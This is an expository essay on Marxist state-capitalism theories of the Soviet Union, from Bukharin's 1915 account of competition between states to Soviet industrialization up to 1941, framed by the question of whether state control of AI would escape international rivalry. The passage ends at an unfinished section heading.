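# State-capitalism theories of the Soviet Union, and whether state control of AI would escape rivalry between states

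## The question and the concepts it needs

State-capitalism theories of the Soviet Union are Marxist arguments that the Soviet economy was a form of capitalism, even though the state owned nearly all of its industry and ran it by plan. The best-known version is *State Capitalism in Russia* by Tony Cliff, a Marxist active in Britain from the late 1940s. Cliff argued that rivalry with the West pushed the Soviet government to keep building up heavy industry and arms, much as rivalry between firms pushes a factory owner to keep investing. He built on the Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin, who had claimed in 1915 that when competition disappears inside a country, it returns as competition between countries.

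State-capitalism theories try to explain why the Soviet government held down what its people could consume in order to build steel mills and tanks. Capitalists usually reinvest profits in machinery because competitors could otherwise drive them out of business, but that reason disappears within a country whose government has taken over every factory. Soviet leaders may simply have wanted steel and tanks, or something outside the country may have left them little choice.

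The question has come up again because some writers on AI policy propose that a government should own or direct its country's leading AI developers, partly to stop them racing one another. A single national effort would still have foreign rivals, which might put as much pressure on it as the companies now put on each other.

### An outline of Soviet dates

The Bolsheviks, a Marxist party under Vladimir Lenin, took power in Russia in the October Revolution of 1917. During the civil war that followed, the new government seized grain from the peasants to feed the towns and the army. It gave this up in March 1921 for what became the New Economic Policy. In *Lenin Explains the Tax in Kind and the New Policy*, a speech to the party's Tenth Congress, Lenin (1921) presented the change as a retreat in which peasants would hand over a fixed tax in produce and could trade whatever they had left. For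 most of the 1920s, the country had state-owned heavy industry alongside millions of small private farms and a good deal of private trade.

The first five-year plan, which began in 1928 under Joseph Stalin, ended that mixture. The state set central targets for industry and forced the peasants into collective farms. Germany invaded in June 1941. The war in Europe ended in May 1945 with the Soviet army in Berlin, and the Cold War, the long military rivalry with the United States, took shape over the next few years. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Much of the argument about compulsion concerns the years from 1928 to 1941, when the state was industrializing rapidly and Germany had not yet invaded.

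### Accumulation and the pressure to accumulate

Accumulation means turning part of what an economy produces into more means of production, such as machines, mills and railways, instead of consuming it. In *Capital*, Marx used the word more narrowly, for the reinvestment of surplus value, which is the value that workers add beyond their wages and that the owner keeps. In his example, a mill owner starts with £10,000 and makes a surplus of £2,000 in a year. If he reinvests the £2,000 in cotton, machinery and wages at the same rate of return, it yields £400, and reinvesting the £400 yields £80. Marx accepted that very different kinds of economy expand their production, but he reserved "accumulation of capital" for those in which the means of production face the worker as capital. The broader meaning suits the Soviet case better, because it does not settle in advance whether the Soviet Union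 was capitalist.

A mill owner alone decides how much of the surplus to spend on himself and how much to reinvest, and Marx called this division "his deliberate act". On the same page, Marx wrote that competition makes each capitalist feel the laws of capitalist production "as external coercive laws", because he has to keep extending his capital to preserve it. An example shows how both statements can be true.

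In this example, two shoe firms each have workers who make 12 pairs in a twelve-hour day. The figures come from a worked example in Marx's *Capital Volume One*, where he doesn't name the article being made. Materials cost 6 pence a pair, the wage is 60 pence a day, and a pair sells for 12 pence, so each firm keeps 12 pence per worker per day. Firm A then buys machines that let each worker make twice as many pairs. To sell twice as many shoes, it cuts its price to 10 pence a pair.

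| Pence per worker per day | Both firms at the start | Firm A, new machines | Firm B, old machines | Both firms, new machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs made | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Price of a pair | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Receipts | 144 | 240 | 120 | 216 |
| Materials | 72 | 144 | 72 | 144 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Left for the owner | 12 | 36 | −12 | 12 |

Marx worked out Firm A's gain, from 12 pence to 36. The loss at Firm B follows from the same numbers. Firm B has done nothing differently, its workers are as skilled as they were the week before, and it now loses 12 pence a day on each of them. Its owner may have been planning to spend his profits on a house. He can still do so, for as long as his money lasts. If he wants to remain an owner he buys the machines, and once both firms have them the price falls toward the new cost of 9 pence and Firm A's extra profit vanishes.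 Both owners are back at 12 pence, with a larger plant that neither can now do without. (The example holds the cost of materials and equipment at 6 pence a pair throughout, which flatters the new machines.)

Marx wrote that the innovation "forces his competitors to adopt the new method". His collaborator Engels wrote in the 1880 pamphlet *Socialism* that every industrial capitalist must keep improving his machinery "under penalty of ruin". Competitive compulsion is this pressure on an actor to do what its rivals do, whatever it would prefer, because falling behind means ruin or defeat.

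A competitor under this kind of compulsion still makes choices. Firm B's owner deliberates, orders the machines and may even become proud of them. So the fact that Soviet leaders debated their investment plans and sincerely believed in them is little evidence for or against compulsion. The test is whether they would have acted differently with a weaker rival, or none. Firm B would have kept its old machines if Firm A had kept its own. If Soviet planners would have built the same mills in a world with no hostile powers, their own aims explain the mills. Rivalry explains at least part of what they did if they would otherwise have invested less and let people consume more. Nobody can run that experiment, so the historical argument depends heavily on timing and on what the planners wrote to one another.

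### The law of value

The shoe firms illustrate Marx's law of value. In a market economy, no one decides how many people will make shoes and how many will make machine tools. According to this law, competition between independent producers determines those numbers, and the rates at which goods exchange, by the labor time that production normally requires. In the example, an hour of labor adds sixpence of value, so a pair from Firm B takes two hours, counting the labor already in the leather. Once everyone else has the new machines, that pair sells as though it had taken an hour and a half, and Firm B earns nothing for the extra half hour.

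According to Cliff, the law of value regulates the terms on which goods exchange, the quantity of each that gets made, and the division of society's working time among enterprises. It therefore also governs how much work goes into consumer goods and how much into machinery, and so the rate of accumulation. When shoes run short, their price rises, shoemaking becomes more profitable, and capital and labor move in until supply catches up. This doesn't happen inside a single factory, where a manager assigns workers to the cutting room or the stitching room without any bidding between the two.

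The Soviet Union is hard to call capitalist because, from within, it looked like the inside of a factory, as Cliff fully conceded. A shortage of shoes in Russia could raise their price, officially or on the black market, but no more shoes would be made, because the government had already fixed how much labor and material went into them. Planners used prices to keep accounts, not to decide what to produce. Cliff concluded that the country, considered apart from the rest of the world, would work no differently if it were "one big factory". The law of value had no source inside it, so he looked for one abroad.

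By Cliff's account, Soviet economists in the 1920s agreed that the law of value had no place under socialism and would wither away as planning spread. An unsigned article in the party's theoretical journal reversed this position in 1943, and in 1952 Stalin wrote that the law operated in the Soviet Union.

Most economists today reject the labor theory of value on which Marx built this analysis, but the argument about compulsion doesn't depend on it. Firm B still goes out of business if we treat the pence in the table as ordinary money costs.

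### Ownership, decision and constraint

Writers on the Soviet economy often treat three separate questions as one: who owns the factories, who decides what they produce, and what limits those decisions. In an ordinary large company, the shareholders own the factories, the managers decide what to produce, and competition from other companies limits the managers' choices.

Firms can be privately owned while officials make the main economic decisions and rivals at home and abroad limit what those officials can decide. Nazi Germany left most firms in private hands, but the state, as Cliff described it, bought more than half of the national product, allotted raw materials, steered investment and fixed prices, which left the owners little to decide. He argued that the government still could not divide up the national product as it pleased, because companies competed for its orders and the powers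 Germany was fighting put military and economic pressure on the whole economy.

Ownership does not even guarantee the ability to decide. In *“Left-Wing” Childishness*, written a few months after the revolution, Lenin (1918) scolded party members who called for a more determined policy of socialization. He wrote that determination was enough to confiscate a factory, but that socializing it required the ability to calculate and distribute properly. He admitted that the Bolsheviks had confiscated more than they had had time to count.

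In the Soviet Union after 1928, the first two answers are fairly clear, at least for industry. The state owned it, and the party leadership and its planners made the decisions. (Whether those officials were a ruling class is a separate dispute.) The dispute over compulsion is about what constrained them. A government that nationalizes an industry changes its owner at once and can change who makes the decisions soon after. Whether it also removes the constraint depends on where the constraint came from. Pressure from other firms in the same country ends when they all have one owner, but pressure from abroad may continue.

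Isteni (2026), in *The Poverty of Terminology*, objects that the label "state capitalism" hides such distinctions. He complains that writers apply it because a state owns firms, directs investment, or uses markets for political ends, or merely because a country belongs to a certain geopolitical group, as if these were all the same. He mainly criticizes how Western scholars write about China, and he would stop using the term for non-Western economies altogether. His complaint about confusion is fair, but it seems a better reason to say which question one is asking than to abandon the term.

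### What "state capitalism" has meant

The idea of state capitalism is older than the Soviet Union. When European states began to take over post offices, telegraphs and railways, Engels warned socialists not to mistake this for socialism. He argued that the more industry such a state took over, the more it became "the national capitalist". Its workers still worked for wages, and the capitalist relation had, if anything, intensified. He thought state ownership contained the technical means of a solution, but that the solution would come only when society as a whole took possession of production.

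Lenin meant something quite different by the phrase in 1918. Bukharin and other Left Communists had warned that Soviet Russia was drifting toward state capitalism, and Lenin answered that this would be "a step forward". He counted five kinds of economy in Russia: peasant households producing for their own use, small producers selling their grain, private capitalism, state capitalism and socialism. He classed the state grain monopoly as state capitalism, along with entrepreneurs and traders working under state control. He told his party to study wartime Germany as the model.

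Lenin justified this with an example in which workers produce goods worth 1,000 and lose 200 of that to petty profiteering and embezzlement. He argued that a politically conscious worker would willingly pay 300 instead in return for order and organization, because a workers' government could later reduce the payment to 100 or 50. The clearest case of state capitalism under the New Economic Policy was the concession. *Concessions and the Development of Capitalism* (Lenin, 1921) defines it as a contract between the government and a capitalist who undertakes to organize or improve a branch of production, such as felling timber. In this sense of state capitalism, the capitalist is a private businessman, and the state that supervises him belongs, at least in principle, to the workers.

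For Cliff, the capitalist is the state itself. In *Varieties of capitalism or variegated state capitalism?*, Dale and Unkovski-Korica (2022) draw on Marx to define capitalism as a system in which producers do not own the means of production and those who do own them compete with one another. Engels's warning rests on the relation between owner and worker, which can stay the same when the owner changes. Competition among owners is much harder to find in a country with only one owner, so anyone who calls such a country capitalist by this definition has to find competition between that country and others. Dale and Unkovski-Korica themselves class the Soviet-type economies as state capitalist and explain them as attempts by late developers to catch up.

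In this report, "state capitalism" means an economy whose state owns the means of production and acts toward workers and rivals as a capitalist firm would, except where a particular writer's usage is at issue. The Soviet state did own its industry, so the theories have to show that it acted like a firm. The definition is close to that of Cliff, who restricted the term to a state that has become the repository of the means of production and called a capitalist war economy "state monopoly capitalism". He noted that Bukharin had used "state capitalism" for both. When Bukharin set out his argument in 1915, he could observe only the war economy. European governments were directing a growing share of their industry, but private owners still held most of it.

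## 1915–1925: Bukharin on competition moving from firms to states

In 1915, trading nations were fighting the First World War, although pacifists such as the English writer Norman Angell had argued that such nations no longer profited from war. Bukharin, then in exile in Switzerland, explained the war in *Imperialism and World Economy* as a continuation of business competition. He argued that big firms had largely stopped competing with one another inside their own countries and now competed across borders with their governments' help.

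### From single firms to state-capitalist trusts

Bukharin began with two ways capital can form larger units. In what Marx called concentration, an owner reinvests surplus value, as the mill owner in *Capital* does with his £2,000. In centralization, existing firms combine or one takes over another, which changes who controls existing capital but creates no new capital. Each process speeds up the other. For example, a firm that has grown can more easily absorb others.

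According to Bukharin, most businesses until about the last quarter of the nineteenth century belonged to individual owners who competed mainly within their own country. As large businesses absorbed small ones, fewer competitors remained, but each put far more goods on the market and competition grew fiercer. Joint-stock companies, which pool the money of many investors, then made it possible to form trusts, which put formerly separate firms under one management. A trust could end competition throughout a branch of industry, but makers of finished goods and producers of raw materials still fought each other over the surplus until banks and combined enterprises joined them as well.

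In the last step, the state joined the financial groups to form what Bukharin called a state-capitalist trust, "one gigantic combined trust whose partners are the financial groups and the state". Competition shrank to a minimum within such a country but intensified between that country and others like it. He saw conquest as equivalent to a corporate takeover. Germany's seizure of Belgium joined two economies of the same kind, as when one steelmaker buys another. Britain's seizure of Egypt joined an industrial economy to an agricultural one, as when a mill buys its cotton supplier.

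Bukharin admitted that the word "trust" fitted only loosely, since a real trust was more centralized and less anarchic than any national economy. He claimed that national economies were becoming more like trusts, though none had fully become one by 1915.

Bukharin argued that peace among firms at home made conflict abroad worse, partly because cartels (groups of firms that agree on prices or markets) used high prices at home to pay for low prices abroad. Suppose a cartel makes steel for 100 marks a ton. A tariff keeps foreign steel out, so the cartel can charge 130 marks at home. If it sells one ton abroad at 80 marks for every two it sells at home, it gains 60 marks at home, loses 20 abroad, and is still 40 marks ahead. A foreign steelmaker that faces competition in its own market has no such profits to cover its losses and will want a tariff too. Bukharin noted that when one state raised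 its tariffs, the others soon did the same.

### From low prices to armies

Small firms compete mainly by cutting prices, which they manage by lowering wages, improving their methods or having their owners live on less. Trusts have more ways to hurt a rival. Bukharin described trusts that owned railways and set freight rates to suit themselves, and cartels that refused to sell raw materials to outsiders or cut off their credit. A trust could also sell at a loss until its competitor gave up, in which case the side that could afford greater losses won, even if its production costs were higher. Some American trusts had hired criminal gangs to tear up railway tracks and blow up oil pipes.

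A state-capitalist trust adds the powers of a government to these. It can raise tariffs, reserve state orders for domestic firms, and lend to a foreign country on condition that it buys from the lender's industry. Bukharin thought that military strength backed these measures even in peacetime, because each side in a trade negotiation knew what the other could do if talks failed. When two powers wanted the same unclaimed territory, military strength openly decided which of them got it.

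He explained his reasoning five years later, in a book titled *Économique de la période de transition* in French (Boukharine, 1920). Two clothing makers can compete by undercutting each other, but a clothing maker and his cloth supplier can't, so they fight by boycott and other direct pressure. National economies are both rival sellers and one another's suppliers, so they compete in both ways. They also struggle over places to invest, and low prices are of little use in that struggle. Bukharin concluded that armed conflict between them was inevitable.

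The step from boycott to war is too quick. A clothing maker who quarrels with his supplier rarely attacks him, partly because the police would intervene. The American gangs show what could happen where the law was weak. No authority polices states in the same way, and this probably does more than the type of competition to explain why their rivalry can end in war.

The argument about armaments still holds despite this objection. Bukharin wrote that each expansion of one state's military power "stimulates all the others", and he called this an example of the general principle of competition. A state whose rival is arming is in the same position as Firm B in the shoe example, except that it risks military defeat instead of bankruptcy. Bukharin also rejected the popular idea that arms manufacturers had caused the war. He wrote that low prices result from competition rather than cause it, and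 he thought that armaments resulted from economic conflict in the same way.

Bukharin used figures for eight countries from a German handbook to show how fast militarism was growing. The table below orders the countries by the change in the military share of state spending. He did not state the currency.

| Country | Years | Military spending per head | Military share of state spending |
|---|---|---|---|
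| United States | 1875 to 1907–08 | 10.02 → 16.68 | 33.5% → 56.9% |
| England | 1875 to 1907–08 | 16.10 → 26.42 | 38.1% → 48.1% |
| Italy | 1874 to 1907–08 | 6.02 → 9.53 | 19.1% → 28.7% |
| France | 1875 to 1908 | 15.23 → 24.81 | 29.0% → 37.0% |
| Japan | 1875 to 1908 | 0.60 → 4.53 | 17.2% → 25.1% |
| Russia | 1877 to 1908 | 5.24 → 7.42 | 34.6% → 35.6% |
| Germany | 1881–82 to 1908 | 9.43 → 18.44 | 28.5% → 28.3% |
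| Austria-Hungary | 1873 to 1908 | 5.92 → 8.49 | 26.8% → 22.8% |

Military spending per head rose by at least 40 percent in all eight countries. But Bukharin claimed that state budgets were devoting "an ever larger share" to the military, and his own figures show this for only five of the eight, or six counting Russia, where the share rose by one percentage point. (Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1877, so its starting figure may be unusually high.) In Germany, spending on arms nearly doubled, but so did spending on everything else. This fits his argument poorly, because Germany, with its powerful cartels, was his best example of an organized national economy. England, which he called the land of "individualism", had one of the largest increases.

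He had a partial defense in a footnote, where he warned that the German and Austrian figures left out extraordinary budgets and one-off appropriations, which could have paid for a good deal of weaponry. They could also have paid for other things, so including them might raise or lower the military share. In the same footnote, he wrote that the American increase was much larger than the figures showed, because they omitted the civil spending of the individual states. That looks like a mistake, because adding civil spending to the total lowers the military share in both years and would normally make the increase smaller too.

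The figures are also a poor measure of the defense burden, because they compare military spending with the state budget rather than with national output. They support the claim that the great powers were all arming, but not the claim that the countries with the most organized economies were arming fastest.

### Organized countries in an unorganized world

Many economists hoped that monopolies would end industrial crises, since a single management would not build more mills than it could use. Bukharin replied that crises would continue even if free competition disappeared completely inside every country, because each national economy now produced for a world market that nobody directed. Even if Germany and the United States each planned their steel output perfectly, they could produce too much if both counted on selling to Argentina. He cited the American steel trust, which with its affiliates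 controlled about 90 percent of the country's steel output but was using only half of its capacity in early 1908.

Bukharin applied the same reasoning to war, which he regarded as a method of competition once competition had spread to the world economy. In his view, a society that consciously regulated its production and distribution would not need war, but the world as a whole was not regulated in this way.

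Bukharin's argument about crises depends on trade. A country that traded little with others could escape most such crises, and the war was already pushing the European powers toward self-sufficiency. Bukharin expected this to reverse when peace came, because the differences in climate, resources and skill that made trade profitable would remain. His argument about war depends less on trade, since a self-sufficient country can still have a hostile neighbor.

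Businesses had made some attempts to organize the world market. Bukharin listed pages of international cartels, including a zinc convention that controlled 92 percent of European output, but he thought most of them mattered less than they seemed to. Many only divided up markets, often in narrow trades such as bottle-making, and few were stable unless they rested on a natural monopoly such as oil. He took joint ownership more seriously, because capitalists from several countries who held shares in the same company had a common interest. But he also saw capital becoming more national, and he expected that tendency to prevail for a long time.

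### Ultra-imperialism and the world trust

Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy, was more hopeful. He argued that capital was becoming so interdependent across borders that the great powers might stop fighting and share the world by agreement, an arrangement he called ultra-imperialism. According to Bukharin, Kautsky compared imperialist violence to the long working day. Workers had forced employers to shorten the day without abolishing capitalism, and they might force governments to give up war in the same way. In April 1915 Kautsky wrote that such a phase was "thinkable" but that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether it could come about.

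Lenin attacked even this cautious version in a preface he wrote for Bukharin's book in December 1915, which was lost in 1917 and first printed in 1927. He accused Kautsky of offering "Marxism on credit", a promise to be a Marxist in a later, gentler epoch. Yet he agreed that ultra-imperialism was conceivable, and he had "no doubt" that capitalism was developing toward a single world trust. He thought the wars and upheavals along the way would destroy capitalism before it got there.

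Bukharin accepted that a world trust, a single authority over all the world's production, was possible in theory, because he saw no economic limit to mergers. Here he followed Rudolf Hilferding, the Austrian Marxist whose *Finance Capital* had described a universal cartel that would direct all production from one center. Hilferding thought internal conflicts would bring such a cartel down, while Bukharin thought it would never form.

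His main reason was that stable agreements require rough equality. A country that produces more cheaply than its rivals, or has a stronger army, expects to gain more by continuing the struggle than by signing. He noted that Germany's most advanced industries preferred to stay out of international agreements. Even two equal powers may fail to agree if one expects to pull ahead. And nobody could guarantee that a rival would keep its word, as even cartels within a single country often fell apart when market conditions changed.

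The equality condition is too strict as he stated it. A stronger party may well sign an agreement that gives it the larger share, and cartels can assign their members unequal quotas. His points about the future and about trust are harder to answer, because terms that match today's balance of power may not match tomorrow's, and no court can enforce them. (Proposals for international agreements on AI run into the same difficulty.)

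Pacifists objected that armaments cost more than they were worth. Bukharin answered that the working class paid most of the bill through taxes, while the owners of capital benefited, including from the bargaining power that an army provides in peacetime. He did not think that uniting only some states would help either, because a united Europe would arm on an unheard-of scale against America and Asia.

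That left two routes to a world without rivals. One power might conquer all the rest, but Bukharin expected the necessary wars to set off revolutions before it could finish. Or workers might impose peace from below, as Kautsky hoped. Bukharin replied that pressure from below would be either too weak to matter or strong enough to end capitalism. He gave little argument for ruling out anything in between, though workers had been strong enough to shorten the working day without being able to overthrow their employers. His answer was that if such gains had no limit, workers could raise wages until capitalists were mere salaried employees, which he considered absurd. But Kautsky's argument requires only that some gains be possible.

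The leading capitalist powers have not fought one another since 1945, which is closer to what Kautsky hoped for than to what Bukharin predicted. But most of them were allied against the Soviet Union for the first four decades of that peace, much as Bukharin had expected a united Europe to oppose powers outside it.

In a footnote, Bukharin considered a hypothetical world trust. It would have no one outside it to trade with, so its goods would no longer be commodities, or things produced for exchange, and the system would not be capitalist. It would not be socialist either, because one class would still rule the other, more firmly than ever. He compared it to a slave economy without a slave market. By this reasoning, a country whose government takes over industry stays capitalist both because it still belongs to a world market and because a propertied class still rules its workers. Cliff would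 later compare the Soviet Union with Bukharin's imagined world trust.

### The exemption of Soviet Russia

Bukharin had capitalist states in mind throughout. By 1915 the German government had set up monopolies in bread, potatoes and nitrates, and piano factories were making shells. Some German professors welcomed this as "state socialism". Bukharin called it state capitalism, because the propertied class still controlled the production that had moved to the state. The same people ran the state and the banks, he argued, and they would now collect their income from a state bank instead of a syndicate's office.

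Bukharin looked to revolution for a way out of the rivalry. Workers would overthrow these governments, and the new power, he wrote, would abolish state boundaries and merge all peoples "into one Socialist family". The revolution of 1917 removed the ruling class in one country but left its borders and foreign enemies in place.

In the spring of 1918, Lenin was recommending state capitalism as a step forward for Russia. Bukharin objected to the phrase, and in *Some Fundamental Concepts of Modern Economics* (Bukharin, 1918) he called state capitalism under a workers' government "an absurdity". He argued that state control of industry could mean socialism or state capitalism, depending on which class held power. But he warned that Russia would end up with state capitalism if the Soviet government left the management of industry to the capitalists who had organized the trusts, because their economic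 power would grow until it either hollowed out the workers' government or overthrew it.

*The ABC of Communism*, a party handbook that Bukharin wrote in 1919 with Preobrazhensky, a fellow Bolshevik economist, gave the general public a simpler version. They argued that a workers' state could not exploit workers because it was their own organization: "A man cannot climb upon his own back." By their count, the state had by then nationalized 3,330 enterprises in thirty provinces, with about a million workers.

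In the 1920 book, Bukharin exempted workers' states in principle by defining state capitalism as a fusion of the capitalist state with capitalist trusts. He was writing during the civil war, while his government was seizing grain and conscripting labor. The essay *In Praise of War Communism* recounts that he admitted a "formal" similarity between state capitalism and the Soviet system but held that the same measure had opposite meanings under each. He argued that labor conscription enslaved workers under state capitalism, but that under Soviet rule it was the workers organizing themselves. The essay points out that officials used this argument to excuse all kinds of abuses.

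In 1915 Bukharin had given two reasons why a country with nationalized industry could remain capitalist: the rule of a propertied class and the world market. His argument for exempting Soviet Russia addresses the class in power but not the world market. A left-communist critic argues similarly in International Review's *1920* that the worldwide law of value would put pressure on the workers even in the best-run workers' state.

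Bukharin recognized the outside pressure. In the same 1920 book he wrote that a revolutionary war exhausts an economy like any other war, and that the Red Army was taking some of the best workers and administrators from production. He considered this one of the temporary losses of a revolution that he expected to spread across the world. If it did not spread, his 1915 account gives reason to think the workers' state would have to keep arming, whichever class was in charge.

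### The 1925 reply to Hilferding

Hilferding had meanwhile become a prominent German Social Democrat and grown more optimistic about capitalism. In the first issue of his journal *Die Gesellschaft*, he argued that capitalism was passing from free competition to an "organized" form, in which conscious management would gradually overcome the anarchy of the market. He also doubted that capitalism had to lead to war. He thought Britain and the United States wanted to consolidate their gains from winning the First World War, so a body above individual states might be able to keep the peace.

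In *Contradictions of Imperialist Capitalism*, Bukharin (1925) agreed that capital was becoming more organized and pointed out that Communists had noticed this long before. But he repeated that ending competition within countries intensified it between them. He argued that anarchy had only changed its form, from competition among countless small firms to a struggle among a few giants. As evidence he cited the recent world slump, which large and well-run trusts had not prevented.

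Bukharin discussed the prospect of a world trust more briefly than in 1915, but more specifically. He thought it could come about by agreement or by the victory of the strongest group. Agreement required equal power, which plainly did not exist. American victory was imaginable, and he told his readers to take American supremacy seriously. But he also listed obstacles to it, including the quarrels among European states, the revolutionary movement in China, resistance from workers, and the differences between the United States and Japan.

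The next two decades fit Bukharin's forecast better than Hilferding's. The Depression began in 1929 in the United States, which had the largest trusts, and by the end of 1941 the United States and Japan were at war. Both events count against Hilferding's hope that better-organized national economies would bring stability and peace. They don't prove that organizing industry at home makes conflict abroad worse, since slumps and wars were common before trusts existed.

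## 1921–1941: Did foreign threats drive Soviet industrialization?

By the time Bukharin answered Hilferding in 1925, revolution had failed to spread to the industrial countries of Europe, and the Soviet Union was a poor farming country facing richer capitalist powers. According to his 1915 theory, such a country had strong reasons to arm, but at first the Soviet Union cut its military. The Red Army had about five million men in the civil war, and by the mid-1920s the government had reduced its regular strength to 562,000. Sokolov (2003) found in *Before Stalinism*, a study of the early Soviet defense industry, that defense spending fell continuously from 1921 to 1926. Party leaders kept warning of an imperialist attack while they gave the army's requests lower priority. Sokolov thinks the country probably couldn't afford a large army.

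### Who would pay for industry

Preobrazhensky, Bukharin's co-author on *The ABC of Communism*, had become the main economist of the Left Opposition, the party faction around the former war minister Leon Trotsky. In *The New Economics* (1926), he argued that state industry was too small to pay for its own expansion and would have to draw on what the peasants produced beyond their own needs. He called this "primitive socialist accumulation", adapting Marx's term for the seizures of land and wealth that got capitalism started. He preferred to do this through prices, which was easier than collecting taxes. The state would charge peasants more for manufactured goods and pay them less for grain.

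Suppose a peasant has grain that would sell for 120 rubles on an open market. A state agency pays 100 for it, and the peasant spends the 100 on cloth that cost a state mill 80 to make. The state gains 20 rubles by reselling the grain and 20 on the cloth, so it has 40 rubles to spend on machinery.

Preobrazhensky claimed that turning prices against the peasants need not hurt industrial workers, because the state could raise wages to cover the higher prices. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz tested this claim in a mathematical model in 1984. In their model, the policy does raise accumulation, but it also hurts workers, because the state has to hold wages down until workers want no more food than the peasants are willing to sell. Later economists found exceptions, including the case where the state can compel peasants to hand over their grain.

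Bukharin, by then the leading defender of the New Economic Policy, expected peasants to respond to bad prices by selling less, as they had when the government seized their grain in the civil war. He wanted industry to grow along with peasant incomes, though he accepted that this would be slower. Peasants who earned more would buy more cloth and ploughs, and state factories could use the proceeds to expand.

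The planners had a similar disagreement. "Genetic" planners based their plans on what existing trends in the peasant economy allowed, while "teleological" planners decided what economy they wanted and worked out what had to change. Bukharin and the head of government, Alexei Rykov, supported the genetic side. Krzhizhanovsky (1928), the head of the State Planning Committee, took the teleological side in *Directions for Drawing Up the Five Years' Plan of National Economy*.

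Both camps said they wanted growth for the sake of consumers. The economist Vladimir Kontorovich stresses this in *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization* (Kontorovich, 2013), because the economy that emerged in the 1930s kept consumption low for decades.

### Stalin's turn in 1928

Stalin sided with Bukharin until they defeated the Left at the Fifteenth Party Congress in December 1927. That winter the peasants sold the state much less grain than it needed. In a May 1928 talk to students, published as *On the Grain Front*, Stalin (1928) attributed the shortage to growing towns and industries, whose demand for grain was rising faster than the supply. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2016) explains more fully in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* that the government was already investing so much that its factories had little capacity left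 for goods peasants wanted, so the peasants had little reason to sell. Early in 1928 Stalin and other leaders traveled to the Urals and Siberia and took the grain by force.

Stalin (1928) told the party's Central Committee in July that peasants were paying "something in the nature of a 'tribute'" through high prices for manufactures and low prices for grain. He admitted this was unpleasant but saw no other source of money. He said Britain had drawn on its colonies to industrialize, and Germany had used the 5 billion francs it took from France after the war of 1870–71. The Soviet Union could not plunder anyone and did not want foreign loans that would put it in its creditors' power. He promised to close the price gap over a number of years. His argument was very close to what Preobrazhensky had proposed, and he made it seven months after helping to defeat the Left.

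Bukharin published his objections that autumn in *Observations of an Economist* (Bukharin, 1928). In November the Central Committee denounced the article and condemned Bukharin, Rykov and the trade-union leader Mikhail Tomsky as a "Right Deviation". Bukharin lost all his leading positions in 1929. The Right also wanted industrialization, but disagreed about its speed and method. In April 1929, Rykov was still praising the country's "unprecedented rate of economic development" in *The Situation in the Soviet Union* (Rykov, 1929), though his condemnation had given him reason to sound enthusiastic.

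Preobrazhensky and Trotsky had not wanted to collectivize the peasants by force. Stalin began doing so in 1929, which gave him the power to make peasants deliver their produce to the state. Neither side in the debate had planned on the state having that power.

### The reasons the leaders gave

The December 1927 congress also adopted directives for the first five-year plan. Kontorovich points out that the first directive referred to a "possible military attack on the proletarian state" and called for the fastest possible growth in the industries that would supply the army and keep the economy stable in wartime. The directives on consumption, growth and foreign trade followed.

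Eleven months later, Stalin (1928), in *Industrialisation of the Country and the Right Deviation*, defended a plan to invest 1,650 million rubles in industry in a year, a quarter more than the year before. He said that conditions outside and inside the country dictated the strenuous pace, not the restlessness of its leaders, whom he called "calm and sober people". Capitalist states abroad had much better technology, he argued, and the Soviet Union could not defend its independence without an industry to match.

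Stalin then said that if workers also ruled Germany and France, the Soviet Union could expand its industry more slowly. This is close to the test for competitive compulsion, which asks whether planners would have acted differently with weaker rivals or none. But he gave two reasons for the slower pace. Encirclement would be less dangerous, and a friendly Germany would trade machines for Soviet food and raw materials. The second reason would hold even without a foreign threat. He also argued on domestic grounds that millions of small private farms would sooner or later bring back capitalism unless industry could supply the machinery to reorganize them. And he was attacking Bukharin's wing of the party at the time, which gave him a motive to stress the danger abroad.

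Stalin made his most famous statement in February 1931, when industrial managers wanted to know whether they could slow down. In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, Stalin (1931) told them that "those who fall behind get beaten" and listed the Mongols, Turks, Swedes, Poles, British, French and Japanese who had beaten old Russia. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up. Hitler was not yet in power, and Japan had not yet moved into Manchuria, on the Soviet border, so Stalin was describing what happens to weak countries in general. The speech has seemed prophetic ever since Germany invaded, ten years and four months later. Fear of defeat was only part of his case, because he also told the managers that their duties to the workers of the whole world ranked above their duties to the Soviet people.

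In January 1933, Stalin had to explain why industry had reached only 93.7 percent of the plan's output target. In *The Results of the First Five-Year Plan* (Stalin 1933), he said that neighboring countries had refused to sign non-aggression pacts and there was trouble in the Far East, so the government had hastily switched a number of factories to making weapons. The switch stopped production at those factories for four months. He conceded that people were short of clothes and shoes, and that the state could have bought cotton, hides and wool with half of the 1,500 million rubles of foreign currency it had spent on equipment for heavy industry. But he argued that the country would then have been as defenseless as China, which had no arms industry and which anyone could attack.

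In the same speech, given three weeks before Hitler became German chancellor, Stalin announced that industrial growth would slow from 22 percent a year to 13 or 14. He said this was partly because new factories take time to master and partly because the country's defenses had reached "the proper level".

### What the country got

By Harrison's figures, household consumption made up four-fifths of Russia's national expenditure in 1913 and barely more than half of the Soviet Union's in 1940. Most of the shift took place between 1928 and 1937, as resources moved into investment and into civilian and military spending by the government. Output per head was 50 percent higher in 1940 than in 1913, so even with the smaller share, an average person consumed roughly as much as before. (This is approximate, because the two shares use different sets of prices.) The first five-year plan had aimed to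 raise consumption per head by two-thirds. Life expectancy at birth did rise, from around 30 years in 1897 to more than 40 in 1940.

Harrison measures national power with an index that averages each country's share of population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The four leading countries stayed in the same order.

| Country | Share of world power, 1913 | Share of world power, 1940 |
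|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 20.2% |
| Germany | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Russia / Soviet Union | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| United Kingdom | 11.3% | 9.5% |

The Soviet Union pulled well ahead of Britain and gained on the United States, but it did not gain on Germany, which was about to invade it. Its score was about 81 percent of Germany's in 1913 and about 80 percent in 1940. The two shoe firms ended up in much the same position, with larger plants but no advantage over each other. Had the Soviet Union stood still, it would have fallen far behind, so the effort wasn't pointless. The index counts steel and soldiers but doesn't measure how well a country uses them.

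### Steel for growth or steel for war

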